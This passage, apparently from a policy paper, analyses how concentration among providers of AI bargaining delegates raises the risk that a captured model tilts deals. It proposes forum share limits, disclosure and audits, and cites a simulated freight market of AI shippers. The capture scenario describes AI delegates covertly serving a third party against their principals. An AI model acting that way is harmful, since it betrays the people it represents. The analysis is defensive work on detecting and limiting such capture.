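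Penalties would also have to be heavy to deter capture, because a small tilt is hard to detect. In the earlier example, capturing the largest provider earned the captor $4.6 million a year. If enforcers had a 10% chance of catching the scheme, the penalty would have to exceed $46 million for each year it ran.

One part of the old law could affect concentration directly. Owens and Law point out that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller. If courts treated the provider as the agent, no provider could supply both sides of a deal. At an H of 0.30, one side would then have to switch providers in about 30% of deals between strangers. In those deals, a captor would have to capture two providers to control both delegates, but would be almost twice as likely to control at least one.

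### Limits set by the bargaining forum

The body that hosts a negotiation, such as a river basin commission, could write its own rules for delegates, including a limit on the share of delegates that run on any one base model. If the limit is c, H within the forum can't exceed c, because each provider's s² is at most c × s and the shares add up to 1. A 20% limit would therefore keep H at or below 0.20, which is lower than all the market estimates given earlier.

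Suppose ten communities take part and a majority decides, so a captor needs six delegates to pass a deal. If each model independently has a 5% risk of being captured, the captor's chances depend on how the delegates are divided among models.

| Delegates on each model | H | Captor holds six or more | Captor holds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
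| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 0.28 | 0.7% | 18.5% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.1% | 22.6% |

A tighter limit isn't always safer. With two models, the captor must control both, but with three models of three delegates each, controlling any two is enough. A forum should therefore choose its limit to fit its voting rule. If a single delegate can block a deal or leak a coalition's secrets, the last column matters more, and a limit makes things worse.

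Agranat and Gal similarly propose using law or technology to stop any single agent in a market from consolidating its users' bargaining power. They admit that this would be difficult to enforce and also recommend lowering barriers to new competitors. Enforcement is easier for a forum, because it can check ten delegates before the talks begin and refuse to seat one that breaks the rule.

### How a market's rules changed what AI agents did

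A simulated freight market offers some evidence that such institutions matter. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI shippers choose among 20 hauliers every day for 30 days. The shippers ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each saw the hauliers' prices, ratings and sizes, and named its top three choices in order. Its load went to the first of the three with room left that day. Hauliers that turned work away raised their prices, and those with spare room cut them. The experiments produced about 190,000 choices.

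The shippers crowded onto a few hauliers from the first day. In the standard version, which used OpenAI's model, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers chose the same haulier that day, and the three most popular hauliers got 79% of first choices on average. For any given set of hauliers, all three companies' models favoured the same one. The market's rules then spread the shippers out, because the favourite filled up, its price rose, and shippers tried others. By the end of the month the top three's share was about 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce. Shippers also paid more, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of transport. When the researchers slowed the price changes, the shippers still spread out, but later, so the limit on each haulier's capacity seems to have been the main reason they did.

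The researchers then changed one feature of the market at a time.

| Change | Top three hauliers' share of first choices at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Show each haulier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Divide the shippers among three AI companies | 41% |
| Keep the list in a fixed order | 42% |
| Show each haulier's popularity | 44% |

Only the first change had a statistically clear effect. It also raised the shippers' net benefit from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit, because far fewer loads went undelivered. With OpenAI's model, the top three hauliers' share also varied with the length of the list, staying at or below 31% when shippers saw up to ten hauliers and reaching 43% when they saw all twenty. With Anthropic's model, it stayed low at every length.

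This concentration was among the hauliers that the AI agents chose, not among the companies that supplied the agents, and nobody had captured any of the models. The weak result for mixing AI companies, which rests on only five runs, is therefore little evidence of how well mixing protects against capture. If someone had made one company's model favour a certain haulier, dividing the shippers among three companies would have limited the damage to about a third of them. Ezaki and colleagues also gave every shipper nearly the same instructions, and regard the first-day crowding as a worst case.

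The comparison with a bargaining forum suggests that publishing providers' market shares would achieve little by itself. Shippers avoided a full haulier because their own load might go undelivered. A principal faces no such risk in joining a crowded provider, so a published share would work more like the popularity score, which changed almost nothing. Limiting how many principals each model can serve, and displaying the remaining places, would be much closer to the change that worked.

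### Objections to limits and disclosure

A limit on each provider's market share forces some parties to use delegates they consider worse. In May 2026, a 20% limit across the consumer market would have forced about 34% of users to switch, mostly from ChatGPT. If their new delegates won 2% less, the loss would equal about 0.7% of the value of all deals, assuming users' deals were of similar size. That is a large loss to accept to protect routine shopping, where losses are small and recoverable.

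The objection is weaker for a single forum. When the communities bargain with one another, much of what a weaker delegate loses goes to another community, so the problem is mainly fairness. The commission could draw lots for the most popular models, or charge the communities that get them and pay the others. It could also let everyone negotiate with the same model but require different models to do the final checks. This would sacrifice less capability, but it would depend on the checkers detecting bias.

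Disclosure creates a different danger, because a captor who knows which model each community uses knows which provider to attack. How much disclosure helps the captor depends on how well it could have guessed. A construction firm with no information would guess the market leader and be right about 46% of the time, so secrecy would cut its success by roughly half if it could capture only one provider. The commission can keep most of that protection by collecting the names in confidence and publishing only H and whether everyone has complied, but it would then need to protect the list.

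A limit may also produce diversity in name only, since ten delegates sold under different brands could all run on versions of Kimi. The rule therefore has to count base models and trace each one back to any model it was further trained from. Ross and colleagues mention possible remedies for AI systems that behave alike, including mandatory disclosure of a model's origins and audits of how closely whole populations of models agree.

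Such audits could help catch false declarations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. Two supposedly unrelated delegates whose errors had a correlation near 0.7 would be worth investigating. But unrelated models are sometimes very similar, and tuning can make related ones look different, so the commission would still need the providers' training records to settle a doubtful case.
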